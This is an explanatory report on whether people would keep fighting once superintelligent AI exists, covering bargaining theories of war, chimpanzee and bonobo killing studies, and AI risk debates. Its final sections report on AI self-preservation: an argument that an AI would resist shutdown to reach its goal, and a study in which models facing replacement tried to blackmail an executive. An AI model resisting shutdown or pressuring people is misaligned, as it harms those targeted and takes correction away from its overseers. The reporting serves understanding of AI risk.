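# Would people still fight each other in a world with superintelligent AI?

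## What would it mean for human conflict to continue, shift or end?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but leaders of the major AI laboratories expect it within years, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on political authority between parties of very unequal ability. This report is about whether people would still fight each other once it existed. Hostility between groups occurs in every kind of human society, among gangs and sports crowds as well as nations and religions. A superintelligence might leave that hostility as it is, give it a new target, or remove the occasions for it. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why rivals fight even though fighting harms both sides, and most of the reasoning about AI and war starts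 from that theory.

### Superintelligence, alignment and conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a level below superintelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the abilities of the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at those of a well-educated person.

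Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. It might run as millions of copies that pool what they learn. They stress that it would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physical and mathematical limits apply to any intelligence, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. So we cannot argue that fighting would stop simply because the AI could give everyone everything.

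Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals agree with those of the people it affects, so an AI can be aligned with one group but not another. An AI that faithfully serves one government can threaten the country next door. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users want incompatible things.

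Conflict is a clash of aims in which each side tries to gain at the other's expense, with or without violence. Firms competing on price are in conflict, and so are parties contesting an election. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein defines war more narrowly, as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal. He notes that most conflicts never become wars because violence usually leaves the parties worse off than compromise would. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence to end war without expecting it to end other conflicts, such as lawsuits and elections.

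### Four outcomes and four situations

People could keep fighting over the things they fight over now. They could fight over who builds AI, who owns it and whether anyone should have it. They could turn against AI itself and the people who make it. Or violence among people could end, because the reasons for it faded, because something stronger prevented it or, in the worst case, because no people were left. Several of these could happen at once in different places.

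Whether human conflict is likely to continue, shift or end depends on who controls the AI and on the AI's goals. For example, suppose two neighbouring countries both claim an ore-rich border province.

**Rival groups each have their own AI.** Each neighbour has a system that does what its government asks. The forum essay *AGI and war* gives a reason why the province could become more dangerous. Today most of a country's output comes from its people's work, which a conqueror can't easily take. Once AI does the work, the wealth lies in land, minerals and machines, which an army can seize. Another essay, *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, considers a leading state and a challenger that are both developing AGI and care more about security than prosperity. It concludes that aligned AGI would not greatly raise the chance of conflict. Both essays rely on assumptions about what states want, so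 neither is conclusive. On either view, the aims are still human ones and the dispute over the province continues.

Suppose two neighbouring countries are in a dispute, and a third power controls the strongest AI, which can disable either country's army. The third power can forbid a war, and the neighbours will probably obey. They then continue their quarrel by lobbying the third power for favourable rulings. The third power's control also creates a new grievance, because no one can hold it to its promises.

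**An AI governs and protects people.** In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. An AI able to detect and stop any attack would act as the sheriff for the two neighbours, and their dispute over the province would go to court. It is less clear whether people would accept such a ruler. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have comparable minds, and that the core requirements of governance are not met when they do not.

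**An AI outside human control does not care about people, but it may still seek the ore.** Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and survival. Both neighbours then risk losing the province to the AI, regardless of which of them owned it. They might join forces, or each might try to strike a separate deal with the AI, but if it is strong enough, neither course may make any difference.

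### War as a failed bargain

Fearon asks why wars recur despite the loss of lives and money. After any war, the two sides end up with some division of whatever they fought over, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. He argues that an explanation of war has to show what stopped them. The usual explanation, that a government sometimes expects to gain more than it loses, does not do this. Neither does the lack of a world government, which explains why states are free to attack but not why they would fight when they could have settled with smaller losses.

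The argument is easiest to see in numbers. In the version that Robert Powell (2006) sets out in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sides A and B dispute a pot worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. War is then a lottery with an entry fee:

- A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war.
- B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

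If A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original value from fighting. Each side will therefore prefer any settlement that gives it more than 0.4. B gets more than 0.4 only if A gets less than 0.6, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting.

The upper end of that range is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), the whole pot less what B could expect from war. (Goldstein's paper misprints this as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which in this example would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.) The range is always exactly *d* wide, so the more destructive war would be, the more room there is for a deal. Relative strength changes where the range falls but not its width. If A's chance of winning drops to 0.3, A expects 0.24 from war and B expects 0.56, so the acceptable splits run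 from 0.24 to 0.44, which is worse for A but leaves as much room for a deal as before.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The leaders must not love gambling, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. And the sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over in any proportion.

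### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose now that each side puts its own chance of victory at 0.7. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war. Together they would need 1.12 from a pot of 1, so no settlement satisfies both. If they are only mildly optimistic and each puts its chance at 0.6, each needs 0.48, and they can still just about agree.

This is an information failure, and Fearon argues that the incentive to bluff keeps governments from fixing it. Two rational governments with different estimates should suspect that each knows something the other does not, and by sharing what they know they could reach a common estimate and settle. But a government that looks stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal, so it will claim to be both whether or not it is. The other government knows this and discounts the claim. In Fearon's formal model, where false claims carry no penalty, weak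 and strong governments alike make whichever announcement brings the smallest demand, so the other side learns nothing and the risk of war is unchanged.

In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The warnings made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russia's leaders had refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they were nearly sure they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds at about even if it struck at once. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia but could hardly share it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

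A government can make itself believed by doing something expensive that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But the most convincing signals often make war more likely.

A and B may still fight even if they agree on the odds of victory, because A may not know how much pain B is willing to bear. A larger demand gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. In Fearon's model, A's best demand therefore usually carries some risk of war.

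Powell thinks that scholars have relied too much on this mechanism. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then the fighters have usually learned a lot about each other's strength and resolve, yet they keep fighting. He also doesn't think ignorance explains why Britain went to war in 1939. British leaders were uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions while the uncertainty lasted. They fought once better information had made them fairly sure that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

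### Promises that nobody can enforce

The other main reason bargaining fails is a commitment problem. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but it collapses because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. The gunslingers face this problem, as do two states when one is growing stronger.

Suppose that A has an even chance of winning a war today and knows that its chance will fall to 0.1 tomorrow and stay there. One pot is at stake today and ten more will follow. A war today decides who owns all eleven, and it destroys a fifth of each. For A, war now is worth

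0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4.

What can B offer instead? It can hand over the whole of today's pot, worth 1. The later pots are the trouble. From tomorrow B would win a war with probability 0.9, so by fighting it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each pot, and no one will believe a promise from B to take less than that. At most 0.28 of each later pot is left for A. The best peace that B can credibly offer is therefore worth

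1 + 10 × 0.28 = 3.8.

A attacks. And 3.8 is generous, because once B is strong it could push A down to 0.08 of each pot, which is all A could then expect from fighting. The two sides could easily find a fair deal, such as halving every pot, which would give each 5.5, well above the 4.4 that either expects from war today. But A knows that B would have good reason to break that agreement once it became strong.

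A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. A preventive war is one that the declining side starts before its rival grows stronger. According to Fearon, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. Both sides in his example know the odds and each other's motives, so the war doesn't result from a mistaken belief.

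Powell shows that, with a long enough future, a shift in power makes war certain in this kind of model if the drop in the declining side's chance of victory, multiplied by the fraction of the pot that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the pot, a sudden drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough. But if the same decline happens in many small steps, the two sides can adjust the split as they go, and each step may be too small to be worth a war.

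Powell finds the same mechanism in two other cases. In one, striking first brings a large advantage, so a government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength, such as high ground. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. The two countries then fought a costly war that both governments had clearly wanted to avoid.

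Historians disagree about how often preventive motives cause wars. A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, concludes that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them readier to gamble but was probably not enough to cause the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

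### Causes outside the model

The model describes two calculating parties who see fighting only as a loss, but real groups often do not fit that description. People who want revenge or glory get something out of the fight itself. In the arithmetic above, this offsets part of what war destroys, so the range of acceptable settlements narrows, and with enough hatred on both sides it disappears. Fearon deliberately sets irrational motives aside, though he says they are doubtless important. Goldstein mentions several from research on ethnic violence, including the fear that spreads when an old status order begins to break down and the temptation to blame a scapegoat for economic trouble. Whether people also inherit a readiness to attack outsiders is a question for biology.

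Leaders may also gain from wars that hurt their countries. Powell models this, and his model can be applied to the same pot. Suppose the faction in power keeps four fifths of what the country has and its domestic rivals get one fifth. The faction has a 30% chance of holding on to office in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. If the country loses the war, both factions get nothing. With even odds of victory and a fifth of the pot destroyed by war, the faction would need about 0.78 of the pot to choose peace, but the foreign rival will concede no more than 0.6. The government therefore attacks, even though the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement.

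Some aims seem impossible to divide, like a throne or a holy place. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle but doubts that it often does, because rivals can usually add money or other concessions, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further, arguing that if war would give one side the holy place with probability *p*, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances and destroy nothing. In his view, the real obstacle is that the loser may refuse to abide by the lottery, which makes this one more commitment problem. The logic is sound, but it assumes that believers would be willing to stake a sacred site on a draw, and Powell himself cites Ron Hassner's work on how firmly people regard such places as indivisible.

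The basic model also leaves out the cost of staying armed in peacetime. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack to escape it.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. The bargaining model can therefore show which changes would make war between two parties more or less likely, but it cannot predict whether a given dispute will end in war.

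## Does the comparison with apes show that people will always fight?

If natural selection gave people a readiness to attack outsiders, some would want to fight even when a good settlement was available, and an AI could not end conflict just by finding better settlements. The main evidence that people inherited such a readiness comes from chimpanzees, which live in communities that defend territories. Parties of males sometimes enter a neighbouring community's territory and kill one of its members.

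### Why killing neighbours can pay

The best-known explanation is the primatologist Richard Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis. In *Killer species*, Wrangham (2004) starts with food. Researchers at Gombe in Tanzania followed one chimpanzee community for two decades while its territory grew and shrank. When the territory was large, adults gained weight, females gave birth more often and more of the young survived. So a community gains if its neighbours become weaker. The same is true of every territorial animal, but most of them only chase and threaten each other.

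Wrangham argues that chimpanzees differ because they can kill with little risk to themselves. A community splits up each day into parties of changing size, so a party of several males will sometimes come across a lone neighbour. Some of them hold his hands and feet while others bite, and the attackers are usually unhurt. The neighbouring community then has one male fewer for the next border fight, so the killers' community is a little more likely to win it and may gain territory in time. If this works often enough, selection favours males who feel like attacking whenever they have overwhelming numbers. They don't have to understand the advantage, and Wrangham thinks chimpanzees may attack because it is exciting.

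The hypothesis predicts that chimpanzees take account of numbers before they attack, and they do. When experimenters played the call of a single strange male, listeners moved towards it only if their party had at least three males. Parties of similar size mostly scream and charge about, sometimes for 45 minutes, until the side with fewer males leaves. The hypothesis also predicts killing in other territorial species whose parties vary in size, such as wolves. In Denali National Park in Alaska, David Mech and his colleagues estimated that other packs caused between 39% and 65% of adult wolf deaths. Nine tenths of the killings happened in winter, when a lone wolf is forty times as likely to run into three or more strangers.

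Wrangham and Michael Wilson gathered figures on 32 human societies without a state. War killed an average of 165 per 100,000 hunter-gatherers a year and 595 per 100,000 subsistence farmers. The chimpanzee rate is 140, or 356 counting suspected cases. These human societies usually fought by ambush, and raiders went home if they met serious resistance. The resemblance to chimpanzees is striking, but the chimpanzee rate is based on only 31 victims at five sites.

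### What 426 years of observation recorded

The largest count so far of killings among chimpanzees and bonobos is in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, *Nature*, 2014). It covers 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a total of 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for 92. The chimpanzee records include 152 killings, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. The bonobo records include one suspected killing. Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims. About two thirds of the killings were between communities, and in those the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one.

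Wilson and his colleagues tested a rival explanation, that people cause the killing by feeding chimpanzees, cutting down their forests or bringing in disease. They compared 16 statistical models of how many killings each community committed. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density. The data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on feeding, human disturbance and the size of the protected area. There were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody has ever fed the chimpanzees.

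The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson defends the explanation that Wilson's team rejected. In *War Is Not Part of Human Nature* (2018), he counts only adults and adolescents and finds 27 killed by other communities in the same 426 years. Fifteen of them died in two episodes, at Gombe in the 1970s and at Ngogo in the 2000s, which together lasted nine years. That is 1.67 killings a year during the episodes and 0.03 a year the rest of the time. His book *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023) examines each site and argues that human interference came before the worst violence. At Gombe, for example, researchers had been handing out bananas.

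Ferguson's count shows that killing comes in bursts and that a community can go for decades without killing an adult neighbour. It doesn't show that people set off the bursts, and leaving out infants removes the most common victims. Wilson's test also has a weakness, because each site's director gave the site a single score for disturbance, which cannot show whether a particular disturbance came shortly before a particular killing. Still, if human interference were the main cause, we would expect at least a rough link between the scores and the killings, but there was none.

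Killing rates also vary widely among chimpanzees. In Wilson's data, the western subspecies did not kill significantly more often than bonobos did. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that the rate at Taï in Ivory Coast stayed low even in years when the population was denser. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports 0.8 killings a year by a community at Loango in Gabon that had only seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre. Wilson's two predictors, the number of males and population density, would suggest few killings there, so they explain only part of the pattern. The University of Michigan's release on the 2014 study, *Natural born killers* (2014), included the comment that "even in chimpanzees killing is not inevitable".

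### The Ngogo chimpanzees

The best evidence that chimpanzees gain from killing their neighbours comes from Ngogo. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring communities, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, which made their territory 22% larger. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and the chance that an infant would die before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. A female who lived to 50 under the new conditions could expect to have 7.4 young that survived to age three, compared with 2.2 under the old conditions.

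A run of good fruit seasons could have had the same effect, but the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion. Infants may also have been safer because the neighbours now had fewer males to kill them. The study covers one expansion by one community, with no comparison community, so it cannot show how often such gains follow. It does add evidence that Wrangham's hypothesis had lacked, since no one had previously traced a link from killings to new land and then to more surviving young.

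The same community later split in two, and one group began killing members of the other. It had grown to as many as 200 chimpanzees, far more than usual. Males and females moved between two loose clusters, Western and Central, and mated with members of both. Several adults who may have linked the clusters died in 2014. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* recounts that in June 2015 a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, went quiet and then ran, and the Central party chased them, which nobody had seen before. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* that the two clusters had become separate groups by 2018. By 2024 the Western group had made 24 attacks and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. Another 14 Central males, none of them visibly ill, had disappeared. Observers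 have recorded at least two more attacks since.

For the Central group this amounts to about 3,376 deaths per 100,000 a year, more than thirty times the usual rate for chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026). The attackers came from the smaller Western group and had fed, groomed and patrolled with their victims for years. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) puts the Western group at 83 and the Central group at 107 when the split was complete. The Western group has since overtaken the Central group in numbers and territory, apparently without losing anyone, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*. Wrangham's hypothesis can allow for a smaller group winning, because it concerns how many chimpanzees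 are present at an attack rather than how many belong to each group.

Aaron Sandel, who led the study, argues that chimpanzees have no religion, ethnicity or ideology, so if broken relationships alone can lead them to kill, cultural differences may matter less in human wars than scholars think. He suggests that friendships across groups may do more for peace than cultural understanding. The evidence supports only part of this. It shows that group killing can happen without culture, but religion could still start wars among people even though chimpanzees fight without it. Michael Wilson, who was not involved in the study, agrees that group killing doesn't require culture. In Michigan Public's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us about how societies fall* (2026), he points out that lions don't have political parties either. He also wants to know what made the chimpanzees' relationships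 change. Both men object to calling the conflict a civil war.

Ngogo makes Ferguson's explanation harder to hold, because the chimpanzees there live deep in a protected forest. Some doubted that the only earlier split on record, at Gombe, was natural, because researchers had fed the chimpanzees there bananas. But Ngogo was not entirely free of human influence. In 2017 a respiratory disease that came from people killed 25 of its chimpanzees, and the lethal attacks on former companions began the following year. The clusters had been drifting apart since 2015, so the disease cannot have started the split, but it could have killed some of the chimpanzees that still connected the two sides.

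Hunger doesn't seem to explain the killing either. Wilson and colleagues describe Ngogo's forest as highly productive and its chimpanzees as well nourished. Sandel suspects they were not short of food when they split, though his team is still checking. Abundant food may even have contributed to the violence. The land that the community took in 2009 led to more births, and Sandel lists the group's unusual size among the likely strains on it. Nobody has shown that link, but the case is a reason not to assume that abundance prevents fighting.

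### Bonobos are just as close to us

Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, and their groups often meet on friendly terms. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Samuni and Surbeck followed two groups for two years in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The groups met nearly 100 times and spent about a fifth of that time together, according to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*. Unrelated bonobos from different groups groomed each other, shared food and joined forces against a third animal. Those who cooperated most within their own group were also the most likely to cooperate outside it.

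But bonobos are aggressive too. Mouginot and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, tracked 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori and a similar number of male chimpanzees at Gombe. The bonobos were aggressive about three times as often, even counting only incidents with physical contact. Another comparison, between males at Wamba in Congo and Kalinzu in Uganda, found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees. To avoid differences between sites, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 22 zoo groups, with 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos. They found no overall difference between the species. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos attacked males more than female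 chimpanzees did. Groups of the same species also differed widely. Zoo groups have no neighbours to raid, so these results concern everyday quarrels and don't bear on the difference in killing between the species.

In August 2024 observers at Kokolopori saw the first infant death to follow an attack between bonobo groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male attacked a mother from the other group near a fruiting vine. Fifteen minutes later a young female from the attackers' group was carrying the mother's baby. Her adolescent brother handled it roughly and dropped it. The siblings' mother then carried it with care and tried to nurse it. It died the next day. The researchers don't regard this as infanticide, because nobody attacked the baby directly. The two groups slept near each other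 that night.

Bonobos rarely kill, perhaps partly because females side with one another against males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three explanations for the high status of bonobo females and found support for such coalitions. Wrangham's explanation is that bonobos have a steadier food supply, which lets them stay in larger, more stable parties, so a bonobo is seldom alone when strangers arrive. If he is right, chimpanzees and bonobos both fit his hypothesis, and they differ in how often they get the chance to kill safely, and perhaps much less in temperament.

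Chimpanzees, too, adjust to circumstances. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful meetings between primate groups, notes that male chimpanzees tend to be peaceful towards a strange female when she is fertile and are more likely to attack her when she is not. It also describes monkeys that are more hostile to their neighbours where the population is dense.

### Other mammals and early humans

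In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez and colleagues (2016) used data on about four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species to calculate the share caused by a member of the same species. Related species tend to have similar shares. From our position on the family tree, they estimated that about 2% of human deaths would be killings by other people, compared with 0.3% for the equivalent share in the ancestor of all mammals. The actual share was close to 2% in prehistoric bands and tribes and many times higher in some later societies, but it is well below 2% in modern states.

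The 2% figure counts every kind of killing within a species, which in many mammals is mostly infanticide. The human figures include murder and execution as well as war, so the 2% shouldn't be read as an inborn rate of war. Rates in actual societies have also been far above and far below the estimate, which makes it weak evidence of any limit on how violent or peaceful people can be.

The archaeological evidence is also inconclusive. The oldest strong case of group violence is the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, which is at least 13,400 years old. Crevecoeur and colleagues (2021) re-examined 61 skeletons from it and found injuries on 41. Some injuries had healed and others had not, which suggests repeated raids rather than one massacre. At Nataruk in Kenya, Mirazón Lahr and colleagues (2016) described about 27 people who died roughly 10,000 years ago, including ten with signs of violent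 death, though other researchers think some of the damage happened after burial. By contrast, Haas and Piscitelli (2013) reviewed more than 2,900 skeletons older than 10,000 years and, apart from Jebel Sahaba, found only four with signs of violence.

Arrows and clubs often kill without marking bone, and few people from that period left any remains, so a thin record of violence doesn't prove that people were peaceful. A broken skull also doesn't show whether the killer was a raider or a relative. Fry and Söderberg (2013) addressed this second problem in *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands and implications for the origins of war* by going through early accounts of 21 nomadic societies, where they found 148 lethal events. In more than half, one person acted alone, and most of the killings grew out of personal quarrels, family feuds, accidents or executions. Almost half of the events came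 from a single society, the Tiwi of Australia. People have clearly killed each other for a very long time, but we don't know whether organised groups were already attacking each other 50,000 years ago.

### Why the step to human war is weak

Even if Wrangham and Wilson are right about chimpanzees, it doesn't follow that people will always fight. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees and bonobos could have behaved like either of them or like neither. Chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers kill outsiders at similar rates, but *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* acknowledges that researchers cannot tell whether both inherited the habit or each evolved it separately. Wrangham thinks that similar circumstances produced the similar behaviour. If he is right, circumstances matter a great deal, and people have since changed theirs almost completely.

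The primatologist Frans de Waal long argued that the focus on killing leaves out much of what apes do. In *Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees* (1979), he and Angeline van Roosmalen showed that zoo chimpanzees tend to seek out their opponents soon after a fight, often to kiss or embrace. These chimpanzees belonged to the same group, though, and nobody has seen two chimpanzee communities make peace, as human groups often do. De Waal pointed out in reply to the 2014 count that most people in most places marry their neighbours, trade with them and let them pass (Weiler, 2014, *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*).

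In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), Wrangham separates reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or insult, from planned attacks with a goal. He argues that people are much less prone than chimpanzees to reactive aggression but very capable of planned attacks. War is mostly planned, which makes it more dangerous in one way, because planners can organise millions of people. But planners also weigh the consequences, so a threat of retaliation or the offer of a good deal can change a general's mind more easily than it could stop a brawl.

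An inherited tendency to attack when it is safe would not explain a war like the First World War either. Raiders in small societies turned back after losing one man, but the generals of 1916 sent hundreds of thousands to their deaths. Armies keep soldiers fighting despite such losses through conscription, pay, drill and the threat of punishment, so large wars depend on institutions. Much of peace also depends on institutions, including treaties, courts and alliances that have no counterpart among chimpanzees.

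Finally, people with the same biology live with very different amounts of violence. War caused at least 28% of men's deaths among the Dani of New Guinea, while the Semai of Malaysia were relatively peaceful. In the twentieth century, the rate of war deaths in Germany, Russia and Japan was in each case less than half the hunter-gatherer average, even including the world wars, and many scholars credit the state with this kind of decline. Sweden fought its neighbours for centuries but has not gone to war with another country since 1814, a change that nobody attributes to evolution.

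People may still have inherited some tendencies that lead to fighting. Wrangham's modest conclusion is that selection left people quick to divide themselves into groups and to exploit other groups' weakness. This is plausible and fits how easily hostility starts. He says these tendencies make violence between groups neither inevitable nor equally likely everywhere, and he predicts little violence when neighbouring groups are evenly matched.

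If AI let one group attack another without risking its own people, it would recreate the conditions in which chimpanzees kill. In the bargaining model, too, there is little room for a deal when war would bring only small losses. The two theories have almost nothing else in common, but both imply that reducing an attacker's losses is more dangerous than making weapons more destructive.

### Will AI treat people as people treat chimpanzees?

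Writers on AI risk often use apes to illustrate the position people could end up in, rather than how people behave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that ours could come to depend on a machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). People didn't set out to wipe out the other apes, but they cleared the apes' forests for timber and farmland, and chimpanzees are now endangered.

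The comparison illustrates well that when one party is far more capable than another, the weaker one's survival depends on what the stronger one wants and how careful it is, even if the stronger one feels no hatred. But people have hunted chimpanzees, put them in zoos and also protected them. The Uganda Wildlife Authority has protected the forest at Ngogo for thirty years, yet a human disease killed 25 chimpanzees there in a 2017 epidemic. Visitors have since had to quarantine for a week before entering. If an AI treated us as people treat chimpanzees, it might clear the land we live on or set land aside for us, and it could harm us by accident even while protecting us.

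The analogy also leaves out how AI comes into being. Chimpanzees had no say in what people would want. People choose what to train an AI to do, can test it before they release it and can train it again if they dislike the result. This advantage is real only as long as the methods work and people remain in charge of them. Other differences make the outlook worse. People evolved to feel something for a creature with a face and a baby, and they need living forests and clean air themselves. An AI might have no such feelings and no such needs. (Some animals of very unequal strength do get along because each provides the other with a service, but people need very little from chimpanzees.)

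The analogy gives us a reason to care about an AI's goals, but we can't use it to estimate odds. It rests on a single case, in which humans far outstripped other apes, and nobody designed humans.

### Does an AI need a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador draw the opposite lesson from evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Our ancestors lived in groups where high rank brought food and mates, so natural selection favored the wish to dominate as well as intelligence. AI has no such history, they argue, so it won't want to dominate unless someone builds that in. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and says it doesn't determine what the end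 should be.

The ape studies mostly support LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate. Bonobos and chimpanzees are about equally clever but treat their neighbours very differently. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is highly intelligent, largely solitary and has little interest in dominating other orangutans. If Wrangham is right, the habit of killing neighbours came from a scattered food supply and parties of changing size, conditions that don't apply to an AI in a data centre.

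The standard reply is instrumental convergence, which does not depend on any wish to dominate. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. If it can prevent that without any downside, doing so is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

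A small calculation shows why the point might apply to many goals. An AI could have a choice between letting itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among four others. If its goal is picked at random, so that each of the five outcomes is equally likely to rank highest, then in four cases out of five the AI does best by staying on. If staying on gives access to *n* outcomes, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves theorems of this kind for a broad class of decision problems.

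On Wrangham's account, a chimpanzee that kills need not want territory, because natural selection favors behavior for its results, whatever the motive. On Russell's account, an AI need not want power for its own sake either. In both cases, it is enough that a rival stands between an agent and something useful, and that the agent can remove the rival with little effort or risk. Unlike a person who loves power, such an AI would have no interest in glory or revenge, and it would stop fighting when it was losing more than it gained. In principle, that makes it easier to bargain with, provided that people have something it needs or can inflict serious losses on it in a fight.

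In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun responded to Russell's coffee robot example by saying that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal without safeguards. Russell has argued for years that it is hard to write down everything a machine should avoid, and that a capable one will find whatever gaps remain. LeCun's answer is reasonable for a coffee robot but weaker for systems whose goals emerge from training instead of being written down.

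The calculation assumes that an AI's goals are chosen at random, but developers train systems to be helpful and to accept correction. An AI that wants to be switched off when asked would not contradict any theorem. Even with random goals, the result may be narrower than people assume. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent with random goals would lean towards keeping those goals, keeping its options open and leaving less to chance, but finds no general lean towards gathering resources or staying alive. He concludes that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

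A different problem for LeCun and Pinker is that today's AI does have a link to human evolution, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition, revenge and war. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one test, emails showed that an executive meant to replace the model, that his plans conflicted with its assigned goal and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two leading models of the time, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. They may have reasoned that they could not reach their goal if replaced, or they may have continued the story as a thriller would. The scenario was contrived and left them few other ways to act, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it does show that a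 system that did not evolve can act as if it wanted to survive.

Human writing is also full of kindness and compromise, and developers can train AI systems for those traits. Developers also select among systems, copying and building on the ones that do well and dropping the rest. Dan Hendrycks warns in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among firms and armies could favour selfish systems. It could also favour obedient ones if customers and governments insist on them.

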